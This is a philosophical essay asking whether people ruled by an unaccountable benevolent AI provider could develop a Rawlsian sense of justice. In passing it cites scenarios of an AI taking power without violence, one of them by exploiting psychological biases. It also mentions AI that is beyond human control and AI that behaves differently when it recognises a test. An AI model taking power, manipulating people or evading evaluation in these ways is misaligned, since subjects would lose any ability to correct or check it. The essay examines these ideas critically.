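# Whether people under benevolent AI rule could develop a sense of justice in Rawls's meaning

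## The question, and the ideas from Rawls it uses

Benevolent AI rule is government by a provider that controls decisive AI (AI strong enough for its controller to prevail against everyone else), serves its subjects' interests and never has to answer to them. The provider pays everyone an income, runs good hospitals, keeps the peace, and leaves people free to worship, marry, publish and travel as they please. Its subjects may complain freely, but they can't dismiss the provider or overrule it by vote. The question is whether people who grew up this way would come to hold principles of justice as their own, or would stay attached to the provider much as small children are to their parents.

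The contrast comes from John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first edition 1971) sketches how people in a just society might grow from childhood obedience into a settled desire to act justly. Rawls had constitutional democracies in mind, not AI rule, but his account ties moral growth to the institutions people live under, so it is a natural place to start when those institutions are so unusual.

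### Who the provider is, and what the case takes for granted

The provider could be a group of people who command AI, such as a company's leadership or a ruling party. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes roughly this kind of future in *Our principles*. In that future, a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). OpenAI says it would much prefer power to be spread among people.

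The provider could also be an AI system that rules in its own right. In *Examining a Benevolent Dictator Artificial Intelligence (BDAI) Takeover Scenario*, Rama imagines an AI that makes the laws, carries them out and judges cases under them. Its only goal is the common good, and it has unconstrained power to enforce its decisions, but it cannot harm anyone. Rama asks a different question, whether such a ruler could gain and keep power without violence, but the scenario is close to the one needed here.

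Who rules may well matter to the subjects' moral lives. Human rulers are the same sort of creature as the people they rule, so a subject can always ask "why them and not me?" An AI ruler with no appetites of its own might have the advantage of leaving all humans on a level with one another, but its subjects may not be able to follow its reasons. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government assume, without stating it, that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. Without this comparability, citizens may be unable to tell whether the ruler is treating them as equals even when it is.

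Both versions of the case stipulate that the provider is benevolent and competent and that its rule is permanent. These assumptions are generous. Rama cites the economist William Easterly for evidence that supposedly benevolent autocracies are associated with bad outcomes more often than good ones. Rost cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that no identifiable group has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that rule by wise guardians would demand. Both are good objections to setting up such a regime, but the stipulations set them aside because they don't bear on the question about moral development. If the subjects of a cruel or incompetent ruler were morally stunted, it would be unsurprising, and we couldn't tell which feature of the regime had caused it. Removing cruelty and incompetence leaves the lack of accountability as the main possible cause.

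People under a benevolent AI provider would not necessarily lack every part of accountability. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into transparency (people can see what the institution does and why), answerability (somebody can require it to justify itself) and sanctionability (somebody can impose consequences). A benevolent provider could publish everything and explain its decisions, but only because it chose to, and nobody could impose consequences if the explanation were poor. Drawing on the republican philosopher Philip Pettit, Rost argues that this makes even a perfectly benevolent governor a source of domination, because domination is having an unchecked power to interfere, whether or not anyone uses it. Rost's framework leaves out the effects on human agency and development, which Rost considers worth assessing and which are the whole subject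 here.

The case also leaves much open. Subjects might run their own firms, choirs, schools and even town councils, so long as the provider could overrule any of them. They might adore the provider or barely think about it.

Nobody lives under such a provider, but in the autumn of 2026 people were publicly debating both its giving and its control. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund that it wholly owns and that might make "direct distributions to specific populations". Two days later, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that the companies promising to share their wealth had not settled how the schemes would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.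 A charitable fund inside a company that is subject to law is very far from benevolent AI rule, though its recipients could end up in a faintly similar position, with money and no say. On control, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the British Prime Minister's Office, quotes Prime Minister Andy Burnham as saying on 30 November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, that even "perfectly aligned AI", meaning AI that wants what people want it to want, might be beyond human control. A well-meaning AI beyond human control is nearly the AI version of the provider.

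### The principles, and how people would choose them

Rawls needed a way to work out what justice requires without letting people rig the answer in their own favour. He used a thought experiment, the original position, in which parties choose the principles that will govern their society's main institutions. The parties know a great deal about economics and human psychology in general, but a "veil of ignorance" hides whether the person they speak for is rich or poor, gifted or not, devout or atheist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains that the parties pick principles from a menu, and that each tries to get as much as possible of certain "primary goods", which are useful for almost any plan of life: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. The parties feel neither benevolence nor envy towards one another,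 but the veil gives each of them reason to look after everyone's interests, since each could turn out to represent anyone.

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles:

1. Each person has an equal right to the fullest set of basic liberties that everyone can have together. These include freedom of conscience, speech and association, and also equal political liberty, each citizen's equal right to take part in settling the laws and who makes them.
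2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they work to the greatest benefit of the worst-off. Rawls calls the requirement about the worst-off the difference principle.

The liberties come first. A society may not trade them away for more income.

A provider with good enough AI could apply the difference principle to income better than any finance ministry in history, and it could also protect freedom of conscience and speech. But its rule denies people equal political liberty by definition, and the most powerful position in the society is not open to all. Benevolent AI rule is therefore unjust by Rawls's standards, whatever its psychological effects. The remaining question is how growing up in relative comfort under this kind of injustice affects people.

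Subjects want incompatible things, so even a ruler who loves them all equally has to decide between them. Rawls's complaint, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that "benevolence is at sea as long as its many loves are in opposition". The provider therefore needs its own principles for settling claims, as well as benevolence, and its subjects will live under those principles whether or not anyone has asked them.

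In the preface to the revised edition, Rawls distinguishes a welfare state from a "property-owning democracy". In his usage, a welfare state aims to keep everyone above a decent standard of life and makes up shortfalls as they arise. A property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills widely from the start, so that citizens can "manage their own affairs" and cooperate on a footing of mutual respect. Rawls wanted a property-owning democracy or a liberal form of socialism, and objected that a welfare state may allow inequalities of wealth that undo equal political liberty. A provider that holds the decisive machinery and distributes the proceeds looks like an extreme form of welfare state.

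People would still need justice in this case, where an AI provider meets everyone's needs. They could still quarrel over who gets the house by the sea, or whose festival closes the main road. Rawls has the parties assume that goods are moderately scarce, and a world without scarcity might have little use for rules about shares, but meeting everyone's needs doesn't end all scarcity. The parties also assume that people hold different views of what makes a life good, and greater output wouldn't remove those differences.

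### The well-ordered society and the sense of justice

A society is well-ordered, for Rawls, when everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do, and when its basic institutions satisfy those principles and people know that too. The knowledge matters. Rawls rules out any conception of justice that works only as long as people don't find out how it works, and gives as an example the Noble Lie in Plato's *Republic*, a founding myth that keeps citizens content with their stations. A provider that kept the peace through flattering stories or hidden nudges would fail this test however happy the results. (Rama's AI ruler might well be tempted, because exploiting psychological biases is one of the non-violent tools that Rama considers for it.)

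Members of a well-ordered society have a sense of justice: a normally effective desire to apply principles of justice and to act from them. The motive matters, so if two people pay the same tax, one because the principle behind it seems right and the other for fear of an audit, only the first shows a sense of justice. "Normally effective" means that the desire usually outweighs temptation. Rawls counts the capacity for a sense of justice as one of citizens' two "moral powers", the other being the capacity to form and revise a view of one's own good. He lists judging the basic structure of one's own society among the main uses of the sense of justice, and the equal political liberties are meant partly to make that judgement informed and effective. The provider's subjects could judge their society's basic structure, but their judgement would have no political effect.

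Rawls explicitly limits his account of moral development to a well-ordered society that realises his two principles of justice. A society under benevolent AI rule isn't one. Applying the account there extends it beyond what Rawls claimed, and each step needs its own argument.

### Stability from the inside

Rawls cared whether people acquire a sense of justice, even if the institutions are good, because of stability, which he discusses in section 69 of the book. A system is in equilibrium when its state will persist until something outside disturbs it. The equilibrium is stable if a disturbance sets off forces within the system that tend to bring it back, at least when the disturbance isn't too great. For example, a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge, but on a flat table someone has to put it back each time.

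A stable society returns to justice after a disturbance, though its particular institutions may change a good deal over time. Suppose a housing official starts favouring relatives. In a well-ordered society, colleagues object, applicants protest, the relatives feel awkward about accepting, and the official may feel guilty. These reactions push the practice back towards fairness. An arrangement is inherently stable when it can rely on its members' own moral feelings to restore justice in this way.

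Under the provider, a monitoring system might spot the favouritism within the hour and reverse it. The houses would go to the right people, probably sooner, but the correction would come from outside the society rather than from its members. Counting the provider as part of the social system doesn't help much, although Rawls does say that the system's boundary has to be settled with care. He gives the members' shared sense of justice a fundamental role among the restoring forces, and here it may have no role at all. The society could therefore be extremely steady and still lack the stability Rawls was after.

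Institutions are stable in Rawls's sense when people's sense of justice outweighs the temptations to act unjustly that the institutions themselves create. This favours the provider, because comfortable people with secure incomes presumably have less reason to steal or cheat. A fairly weak sense of justice might then be enough, though its weakness would be hard to notice until something went wrong.

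### Four ways it could turn out

Suppose the payment system makes a rare mistake and credits one household with double its allowance, at the expense of strangers in a distant province. The household is sure nobody will ever find out. What its members do depends on the kind of moral life they have.

People may have settled into prudent compliance, following the rules because doing so benefits them. In that case, they keep the money. Rawls finds this outcome in its pure form in a common reading of the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, though he thinks the reading is mistaken. On that reading, if people only ever pursue their own interests, the best a lawgiver can do is arrange matters so that self-interest produces good behaviour. A provider with excellent surveillance and generous rewards could do this almost perfectly without ever learning whether anyone cared about justice.

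Under a morality of authority, people follow precepts because they come from an authority they love and trust. The household gives the money back and feels bad for having hesitated, because the provider has been good to them and wouldn't want them to keep it. If the provider told them to keep it, they would do so with a clear conscience. Rawls treats this as the morality of children, who cannot assess the precepts their parents give them. Adults who cannot follow their ruler's reasoning may be in much the same position, and they would not grow out of it.

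The subjects develop a morality of association among themselves. Out of friendship and trust, they try to live up to the standards of their roles as colleagues, neighbours or teammates. A household with this morality would never cheat the family next door, and would return the money at once if keeping it hurt people they knew. They would feel much less bound to strangers in a distant province.

With a full sense of justice, or a morality of principles, the household returns the money because it belongs to the strangers, and would object if the provider told them to keep it. Rawls allows that a morality of principles can have different contents, and that even utilitarians could have one. So a subject might have a morality of principles and still support the provider, on the principle that whoever produces the most welfare should rule. Rawls would think that principle mistaken, but it would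 be the subject's own, and the subject could use it to oppose the provider if the welfare stopped.

Real populations would surely be a mixture, and one person might be a loyal friend at work but relate to the provider as a child does to a parent. The four kinds of household would be hard to tell apart, because they all behave alike on an ordinary day, when the payments are correct and the provider's instructions are fair. They behave differently only when someone could cheat unseen, when the people who lose out are strangers, or when the provider is wrong. A provider as competent as the case supposes would make such days rare.

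### What argument can settle and what needs evidence

Part of the inquiry is philosophical, and surveys and experiments won't settle it. Does loyalty to a just ruler ever count as a sense of justice? Can institutions that nobody may contest be just enough to inspire one? Would having one be good for the subjects, or only frustrate them (Rawls's problem of congruence)? Rawls makes a similar point about his theory as a whole when he says that psychology alone can't establish that one conception of justice is better than another.

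Whether people raised under a provider would move beyond obedience is an empirical question. Rawls wanted the psychology in his book to be true and consistent with existing knowledge, but he admitted that it gave only the main outlines. Much of the relevant research came later.

Benevolent AI rule has never existed, so that research bears on it only by analogy, and each analogy is imperfect. Children outgrow their parents' authority. Autocrats are seldom benevolent, and their rule ends when they die, if not before. Experiments are short, and people who rely on a chatbot today can stop using it and can still vote.

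## How a sense of justice forms, according to Rawls

Rawls describes moral growth in three stages. Children begin by obeying parents they love. As they get older, they learn to be good friends, teammates and colleagues, and in a just society they then come to care about the principles of justice themselves. He explains each stage with a psychological law, a tendency that holds other things being equal. The conditions under which these laws hold matter at least as much as the laws, because a benevolent AI ruler might satisfy some of them and not others.

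### Rousseau, Piaget and a hypothetical story

The account first appeared in Rawls's paper "The Sense of Justice" (1963), which Xavier (2021) translated into Portuguese in *O Senso de Justiça em John Rawls*. Rawls began from *Emile* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau's book about the education of an imaginary boy, and wanted to show how its view of the sense of justice might be true. In Rawls's summary, Rousseau thought that the sense of justice was "a true sentiment of the heart enlightened by reason" that grows out of our earliest affections, rather than a product of the intellect alone.

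In *Rousseauian Heritage of Rawls's Moral Psychology*, Wang connects Rawls's first law to a passage about an infant and its nurse. At first the infant clings to the nurse out of habit, because she is useful. It starts to love her only when it understands that she also wants to be useful. All three of Rawls's laws depend on this difference between benefiting people and intending to benefit them.

Rawls took the contrast between a morality of authority and the moralities that come after it from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who studied how children think about rules. He thinks the stages come in this order because what people have to learn gets more complex, from precepts to roles to a system of principles. He doesn't claim that the stages are innate.

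Rawls also tries to combine two older views of moral learning. Empiricists from David Hume onwards thought people often lack a motive to do right, so society has to supply one through praise, blame and punishment. Rousseau and Immanuel Kant thought the motive develops by itself as people come to understand their place among others. Rawls agrees with the empiricists that moral learning gives people new motives, and with Rousseau and Kant that it depends on growing understanding.

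In the 1963 paper, Rawls calls his account of how a sense of justice forms purely hypothetical and doesn't claim that it describes what really happens. The book limits the account to a well-ordered society. Hetherington (2012), in *The Roles of Moral Psychology in the Philosophy of John Rawls*, identifies six separate roles for moral psychology in Rawls's theory, such as showing that a just society could last, and concludes that, by Rawls's own criteria, the theory still needs a great deal of psychological and sociological research. Rawls's psychological laws are careful hypotheses rather than established findings.

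### The morality of authority

Young children know too little to judge their parents' rules, and they don't yet have the idea of a justification. Rawls wants to explain how they still come to follow these rules when they expect neither reward nor punishment.

His answer starts with love. According to the first law, if the family's institutions are just, and if the parents love the child and plainly show it by caring for the child's good, then the child recognises their love and comes to love them. (The 1963 version left out the condition about just families, though Rawls said there that a full account would need it.)

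Parents who care for a child's good feed it, but they also enjoy its company, encourage its efforts and support its sense of competence. Rawls guesses that their love leads to the child's love in several steps. The child feels sure of its own worth, because the most powerful people in its world value it for its own sake, however it performs. It comes to trust them and its surroundings, so it tries things out, gets better at them and gains self-esteem. It connects its parents with this success and enjoyment, and comes to love them for it. Rawls means a real change in what the child wants, not a pretence of love to get things from its parents.

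A child who loves and trusts its parents tends to accept their rules and wants to be like them, but it also wants things that the rules forbid. When it gives in to these desires, it feels what Rawls calls authority guilt. It shares its parents' view of what it has done, and wants to confess and make up with them. Rawls admits that in small children this guilt is hard to tell apart from fear of punishment or of losing their parents' love. In the 1963 paper he adds that good parenting can provoke rebellion, because a child with some self-esteem may find its dependence humiliating.

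Besides loving the child, the parents must deserve admiration, set clear and justifiable rules suited to the child's level, give reasons as far as the child can understand them, and follow the rules that apply to them too. Harsh, unjustified rules backed by physical punishment hinder the child's moral development.

The philosopher John Deigh, whose criticism Wang discusses, thinks this first step fails. He argues that love can explain why children identify with their parents, but not why they accept their parents' authority. For example, a girl who breaks her brother's toy may be sorry because she loves him, without thinking he has the right to give her orders. Deigh calls this feeling remorse and says Rawls confuses it with guilt. In Deigh's own explanation, which follows Sigmund Freud, children start out afraid of their parents' power. As they come to see themselves as part of a moral order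 that their parents preside over, their fear of power becomes respect for authority, and their fear of punishment becomes a tendency to feel guilty.

Wang replies that Rawls treats love as necessary but not sufficient, and points to Rawls's other conditions. Wang also argues that fear explains even less than love does. A person with a gun to their head will obey, but wouldn't feel guilty if they disobeyed.

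The point about fear is good, although Deigh does say that the fear has to change into something else. The appeal to Rawls's other conditions is less convincing. A child might love and admire its parents, understand their rules perfectly, and still see the rules only as what its parents happen to want. The child must also come to believe that its parents have a right to ask these things of it, and neither Rawls nor Deigh says much about how that happens. So even adults' fondness for a ruler wouldn't show that they accept the ruler's right to rule.

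### Adults under a morality of authority

Children are supposed to outgrow this stage, but Rawls also describes a "developed" morality of authority, whose followers may fully understand the basis of the rules. They love and trust somebody in authority, or at least accept that person as worthy of the position, and they think it their duty to obey without question. They leave the consequences to those in charge. They prize obedience, humility and fidelity, and regard disobedience, self-will and temerity as the main vices. They consider even asking questions a fault, because it expresses doubt and distrust.

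Rawls accepts the morality of authority in some practices, where the demands are so unusual that somebody has to be able to give orders (a ship's crew in a storm might be an example). But the principles of justice determine when this is so, and he allows this morality only a restricted role in a society's basic arrangements.

Rawls criticizes it much more harshly as the morality of a whole society. There, he says, it typically demands self-sacrifice for a higher good and belittles the worth of individuals and smaller associations. People are supposed to overcome their own emptiness by serving something larger, and he expects this to lead to self-hatred.

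He gives no evidence for this, and it sounds more like a militarised state or a strict religious order than a ruler who asks for very little and pays everyone an income. But the virtues and vices on Rawls's list don't depend on sacrifice. People could live comfortably all their lives and still regard obedience as a virtue and asking questions as rude.

### The morality of association

As children grow, they take on roles in a series of associations. Rawls counts the family as a small association, followed by school, the neighbourhood and games with friends, and later by jobs, marriage and citizenship. Each role has standards, such as those of a good pupil, a good sport or a good colleague, and people learn them partly from the approval and disapproval of others.

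This takes intellectual skill. A goalkeeper has to realise that the defenders see the pitch differently and have different jobs to do, work out from their movements what they intend, and adjust. Rawls thinks that a series of increasingly demanding roles teaches people to do this with many points of view at once, and to see them as parts of one system of cooperation. But a swindler needs the same skills, unless, Rawls adds, he has overwhelming force. So understanding other people doesn't by itself make anyone care about them.

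According to Rawls's second law, people develop friendship and trust towards the other members of a social arrangement when those members fulfil their duties and live up to their roles, and evidently intend to. They see this reliability as a form of goodwill and return it. The law assumes that they have already become capable of fellow feeling through their parents' love, and that the arrangement is just and everyone knows it is. Rawls pictures newcomers joining one by one, or in groups of limited size, and forming these ties as they watch established members do their part. Some members are also so skilful or admirable that newcomers want to be like them, which Rawls links to his Aristotelian Principle, roughly the idea that people enjoy exercising more complex abilities.

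People who let their associates down feel what Rawls calls association guilt. They want to repair the harm, admit that they acted unfairly and apologise. They accept that others may blame or punish them, and find it harder to be angry with anyone else who lets the group down. Rawls says that if members never felt any of this, their friendship would be only a show.

In the 1963 paper, Rawls compares these ties with the sovereign imagined by the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Cooperation is fragile because each member may gain by shirking while the others work, and because anyone who suspects that the others are about to shirk has reason to get out first. Friendship and trust remove both dangers. Hobbes's sovereign also removes them, by watching everyone and punishing offenders, provided that people believe in the sovereign's power.

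The most demanding role is equal citizen, which everyone in a well-ordered society holds. Rawls thinks everyone in this role is meant to have political views about the common good. Citizens at this level see one another as equals and friends, cooperating for the advantage of all.

### The morality of principles

Good citizens of this kind already understand the principles of justice. But Rawls thinks that for some time they may follow these principles mainly out of friendship and a wish for approval, much as a player might want to be a good sport. He then has to explain how they come to want to be just people.

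The first part of Rawls's explanation is practice. Citizens who take an interest in politics, and people who hold legislative, judicial and similar offices, constantly have to apply and interpret the principles of justice. This requires them to take up other people's points of view, as they learned to do in their earlier roles, but now a legislator, for example, does so to strike a reasonable balance between the claims of landlords and tenants, rather than to predict what someone will do next, as a chess player would.

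Rawls describes a four-stage sequence of standpoints. People choose the principles of justice in the original position, then think as delegates to a constitutional convention, then as legislators, and finally as judges and officials who apply the rules to particular cases. By taking up these standpoints as the situation requires, people eventually master the principles and see what they protect and why everyone gains from them.

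The second part, Rawls's third law, explains why people want to act on principles as well as understand them. It assumes that people have formed attachments to their parents and associates, that their society's institutions are just, and that everyone knows this. They then acquire the corresponding sense of justice as they recognise that they and the people they care about benefit from these institutions.

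In the account leading up to the law, Rawls describes taking part in politics as the way people come to master the principles of justice. He does not include it among the law's conditions. If political practice is just one good way to learn the principles, people without a vote might learn them another way, but if it is essential, the law as Rawls words it is missing a condition.

Aguayo Westwood (2020), in *The role of the sense of justice in Rawls’ theory*, suspects that this account is circular. People seem to need a sense of justice before they can accept the principles of justice, yet according to the third law they acquire that sense by living under institutions that already follow those principles. Aguayo Westwood responds by separating two arguments. The original position is meant to justify the principles, and the psychology is meant to show that a society which already follows them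 would be stable. This saves the theory, but it leaves Rawls with much less to say about people whose institutions are unjust to begin with.

People who reach this stage can feel principle guilt, which Rawls regards as guilt in the strict sense. They explain their guilt by saying they violated a principle, for example by taking more than their fair share or breaking a just rule. The victims may be strangers. Large societies need people to feel guilt toward strangers, because "no citizen is a friend to all". People still feel guiltier about betraying a friend than about cheating a stranger, and Rawls concludes that the betrayal is a worse wrong.

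Rawls thinks people can care about principles of justice because these principles are agreed ways of advancing human interests, so caring about them is continuous with caring about people. He accepts that nobody would care about a pointless principle, such as a rule against looking up at the sky on Tuesdays. He also rejects the idea that the highest motive is to do right simply because it is right, with no further explanation, since such a motive would be as arbitrary as a preference for tea over coffee.

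The philosopher Michael Pritchard argued that a morality built on returning benefits gives people no reason to respect those who can't contribute, such as people with severe disabilities. Wang answers that in the last stage of Rawls's development, people's moral attitudes no longer depend on what particular others do for them. This is true, but Pritchard could still ask how people reach that stage, since under the second law they become friends with people who do their part. On that question Wang claims only that Rawls's psychology is more realistic than its rivals.

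### What makes the sense of justice stronger

All three laws describe people answering in kind, a tendency that Rawls calls "a deep psychological fact". He distinguishes it from learning by reward. People don't come to care about a vending machine's welfare, however reliably it delivers, because it has no good intentions towards them. Recognising that others mean us well gives us new final ends, which are things we want for their own sake. Someone who has come to love a friend wants the friend to flourish, whereas a traveller who hears of a better road wants to take it only in order to arrive.

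Rawls names three things that strengthen the resulting sense of justice. Unconditional care for people's good raises their sense of their own worth, which makes them readier to respond in kind. Clear and convincing reasons for the rules make the principles easier to understand. Finally, people are more drawn to principles when those who follow them plainly believe in them and live in ways worth imitating.

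The laws also strengthen one another. People with closer friendships care more about the people who benefit from just institutions, so their sense of justice grows. A firmer sense of justice makes them more reliable, so others trust them more. Adults who are just and confident of their own worth are more likely to care for their children in ways the children can see. Rawls therefore expects the forces that hold a just society together to increase over time, up to some limit. By the same reasoning, weakening any one of the laws ought to weaken the other two, though Rawls doesn't discuss this at length.

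He then compares his principles with the principle of utility, which favours whatever produces the greatest total or average well-being. Suppose a system of water rights raises each townsperson's well-being by 15 units and lowers each farmer's by 4. There are as many farmers as townspeople, and the farmers were already worse off. The total rises, so a utilitarian society adopts the system and openly tells the farmers why. For the second law to hold, the farmers would have to feel friendly towards the townspeople for following rules that make the farmers even worse off. Rawls would find that surprising, and thinks suspicion is more likely. The farmers could accept the system out of sympathy for everyone else, but Rawls believes sympathy that strong is fairly rare, and that losing out in this way damages people's self-esteem.

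Under the difference principle, the farmers would know that the townspeople may have advantages only if those advantages benefit the worst-off, so the farmers would have something to reciprocate. They could also check more easily whether their society was keeping its promises, because it is simpler to notice that someone has lost an equal liberty than to calculate whether an inequality raises total welfare.

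This is a strong argument about societies that openly sacrifice some people for others. It is weaker if a utilitarian society is so rich that everyone does well. Rawls doesn't claim to have found the most stable conception of justice. He says that such a judgement is far beyond his "primitive theory", and that his principles only have to be stable enough.

### Telling the moralities apart

Rawls doesn't set out a test for which morality a person has, but four signs emerge from sections 72 and 73 of the book.

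| Sign | Morality of authority | Morality of association | Morality of principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason people give for their guilt | They disobeyed someone they love and trust | They let down friends or associates | They broke a principle, for example by taking more than a fair share |
| Concern for strangers | As much as the authority asks for | Weak, because they have no ties to them | Strangers have claims of justice too |
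| Reform of institutions | They leave it to the authority | They care mostly about their own group's arrangements | They support just reforms, including ones that go beyond their own benefit |
| When approval and punishment stop | They carry on while their love and trust last | They waver as their ties and need for approval weaken | They carry on |

The reason people give for a feeling is the most direct sign of which feeling it is, because Rawls distinguishes moral feelings by their explanations, not by bodily sensations. Someone who mentions only the punishment they expect is describing fear. The explanation needn't be true, so a person who wrongly believes they took too much still feels guilty. Rawls also discusses someone from a strict religious sect who no longer thinks it wrong to go to the theatre but still feels uneasy there. He doesn't call this proper guilt, because the person doesn't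 intend to apologise to anyone or stay at home next time.

A complaint doesn't by itself show that someone has a sense of justice. People without one can be furious with someone who cheats them, but Rawls says they can't feel resentment or indignation, because people explain those feelings by appealing to a moral principle. A crowd shouting about late payments may be angry, indignant or both. To find out which, one would have to ask what wrong they think someone has done.

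Rawls sets a fairly low minimum for supporting reform. A sense of justice makes people willing to work for just institutions, "or at least not to oppose" them, and even a thoroughly passive population could meet that minimum. Stronger evidence of a sense of justice would be people pushing for changes that justice requires even when the existing arrangements suit them well.

Removing punishment would expose only those who had been obeying out of prudence, because even a child with a morality of authority, as Rawls defines it, follows rules without the prospect of reward or punishment. Disapproval is a harder test of whether people act on principle, since those who do have a reason to carry on when their friends sneer or when the authority they love tells them to stop.

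## Rawls's three laws applied to a provider nobody can hold to account

Whether benevolent AI rule meets the conditions of Rawls's three laws can only be inferred from what Rawls wrote. Most likely, the first law would work almost as usual and the second would work in some parts of life. The third would not work in the form Rawls gave it.

### Families, and machines that care for children

The first law depends on families being just and parents visibly loving their children. Benevolent AI rule leaves families alone, and parents with secure incomes and free time might show their love better than parents who work two jobs. Their children could learn love and trust, and feel guilty about disobeying, much as children do anywhere.

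The law describes how a child comes to love particular people who delight in that child, which involves more than paying for the school and the hospital. It doesn't predict that adults will love a government. Rawls mentions another kind of psychological law, suggested by the sociologist George Homans, which says that the more someone in authority leads people, the more they respect that person. He thinks laws of this kind have a very limited scope, because how people regard a leader depends on whether the whole arrangement is just and serves what they take to be their legitimate interests. So people wouldn't automatically form a childlike attachment to the provider.

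AI could also take over some of the care that parents give. If a machine soothes the baby at night, later listens to the child read, and detects a fever first, the parents may love the child just as much but have fewer occasions to show it. Rawls's first law depends on the child being able to recognise that love.

The child might come to love the machine instead. Rawls grants that some arrangement other than the family might turn out to be better, and supposes that one could adjust his account to fit it. But the parental love he has in mind includes taking pleasure in the child's company, which a machine without feelings could only appear to do. A small child probably couldn't tell the difference, so an attachment might form anyway, but it would rest on a mistake that the child could later discover.

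Rawls also wants parents to explain the principles behind their rules as the child grows up. Parents under the provider can explain why hitting is wrong. If the child asks why the provider decides where the railway goes, and why nobody may overrule it, they can say that it decides well, but not that people like them agreed to this arrangement or could change it. The lack of that explanation might matter a good deal to a fifteen-year-old, though it hardly matters to a five-year-old.

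### Duties that matter when machines do most of the work

Rawls applies the second law to associations of every size, from games between friends to the national community. A choir can share out its solos fairly, and its members can know that it does, even if the country's government is unjust. It therefore seems reasonable to apply the law to the choir on its own, though Rawls doesn't discuss this. Subjects could make friends there in the way he describes, by seeing others turn up and do their part when they could have stayed at home.

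Members need duties that others can see them perform. In an ordinary hospital, a nurse who skips a night shift leaves colleagues with more patients. They resent it, and the nurse feels guilty and offers to cover the next one. If a machine takes over the ward within a second, nobody is worse off and the nurse has nothing to make up for. Turning up no longer shows much goodwill either, because nobody is relying on the nurse.

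Humans would keep some roles because people want a human in them, such as a friend at their wedding or an opponent at chess. Machines are more likely to take over roles that people value for their results, such as driving buses or checking prescriptions. Subjects could try to reserve some of this work for humans, for instance by running a lifeboat with a volunteer crew. But people would depend on the crew only if they might drown when it failed, and a benevolent provider would presumably keep a rescue drone ready. The more reliably the provider protects people from one another's failures, the fewer occasions they have to trust one another.

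Rawls cared about work for a related reason. In his later writing on relations between countries, he says that without long-term security and the chance of meaningful work, people lose the sense that they are "members of society and not simply caught in it". He therefore includes society as employer of last resort among the arrangements a liberal democracy needs. The provider's payments would give people long-term security but not meaningful work.

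By definition, nobody under the provider is an equal citizen in Rawls's sense. Rawls expects that role to connect the standards of people's own groups with principles for the whole society. A subject might belong to a fair choir, chess club and street committee without ever having to settle anything important on equal terms with strangers from other parts of the country.

### Could an AI system be an associate?

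If machines do most of the work, many of a subject's colleagues and teachers will be AI systems. Under Rawls's second law, people come to trust associates who evidently intend to do their part. So it matters whether an AI system can have that intention and whether people could recognise it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system with no feelings at all could in principle have a sense of justice. Rawls wants people to act from principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that this requirement, which sounds like one about people's inner lives, addresses his worry about people who comply while it suits them and will stop when the balance of power shifts. It therefore calls for a commitment that people keep in all sorts of circumstances, including those where they would gain by breaking the rules. Training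 might give an AI system such a commitment without giving it any experiences.

They treat attachments the same way. They hold that valuing other people doesn't reduce to having warm feelings about them, and that an AI system could value people by reliably giving weight to their flourishing for its own sake.

They even think an AI system's commitment might be easier to check than a person's. Testers could put the same system through a simulated vote, first in the majority and then in the minority, and see whether it keeps to the principles both times. (They acknowledge that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave differently.)

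This account explains well why reliability matters, but it accepts too many sources of reliability. The mechanisms it lists include software that monitors a system and blocks any proposed action that breaks the rules. A speed limiter doesn't give a driver any respect for the law. One could count the driver and the limiter together as a single law-abiding system, but it would be a mistake to trust the driver on that basis.

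Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think today's AI systems have a sense of justice. They say current models can analyse moral questions well but are "deeply inconstant" when they have to act. They also base their case on Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, which avoids taking sides on disputed questions about the mind. They expect some of their arguments to fail for *A Theory of Justice*, which contains the three laws. The difference matters for friendship because, in *A Theory of Justice*, people who care for someone enjoy that person's company, fear for them when they are in danger, and grieve when they die. An AI colleague without feelings might protect a friend's interests as reliably as any human without feeling any of this.

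Even if an AI colleague has the right commitment, the people around it still have to see that it does. Ordinary subjects couldn't run the tests, and under benevolent AI rule the provider would control who could. Friendship also grows as people watch the same member over time, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that an AI system could split into copies, merge them again or return to an earlier version, which raises puzzles about its identity. They also suspect that an AI trained on a vast record of human writing would understand humans far better than humans could understand it. That would be a difficulty for the second law, because Rawls thinks people acquire a morality of association partly by learning to see things as their associates do.

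An AI colleague with a stable identity and a long record of reliability could probably earn people's trust, and perhaps some friendliness. An AI ruler is a harder case, because associates live under the same rules and can hold one another to them. A ruler whom nobody can hold to the rules, whether human or AI, isn't an associate in this sense, however fair-minded.

### What subjects could give back

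The laws rely on people answering in kind, which is difficult when the provider needs so little. It has no use for its subjects' labour, taxes or votes. Human rulers might at least enjoy their subjects' affection. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would say that things could still go better or worse for an AI ruler without feelings, judged by its own aims, which might include scientific discovery. Its subjects could wish it success in its research, but they could do little to help.

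A baby can't repay its parents either, but the first law still applies. This may be the best reason in Rawls for expecting a childlike attachment, although he doesn't apply it to adults himself. When somebody powerful plainly cares for people who have nothing useful to offer, they can return only love and trust, as children do with their parents under the first law. Rawls expects associates, by contrast, to each do a share of the work that benefits the others.

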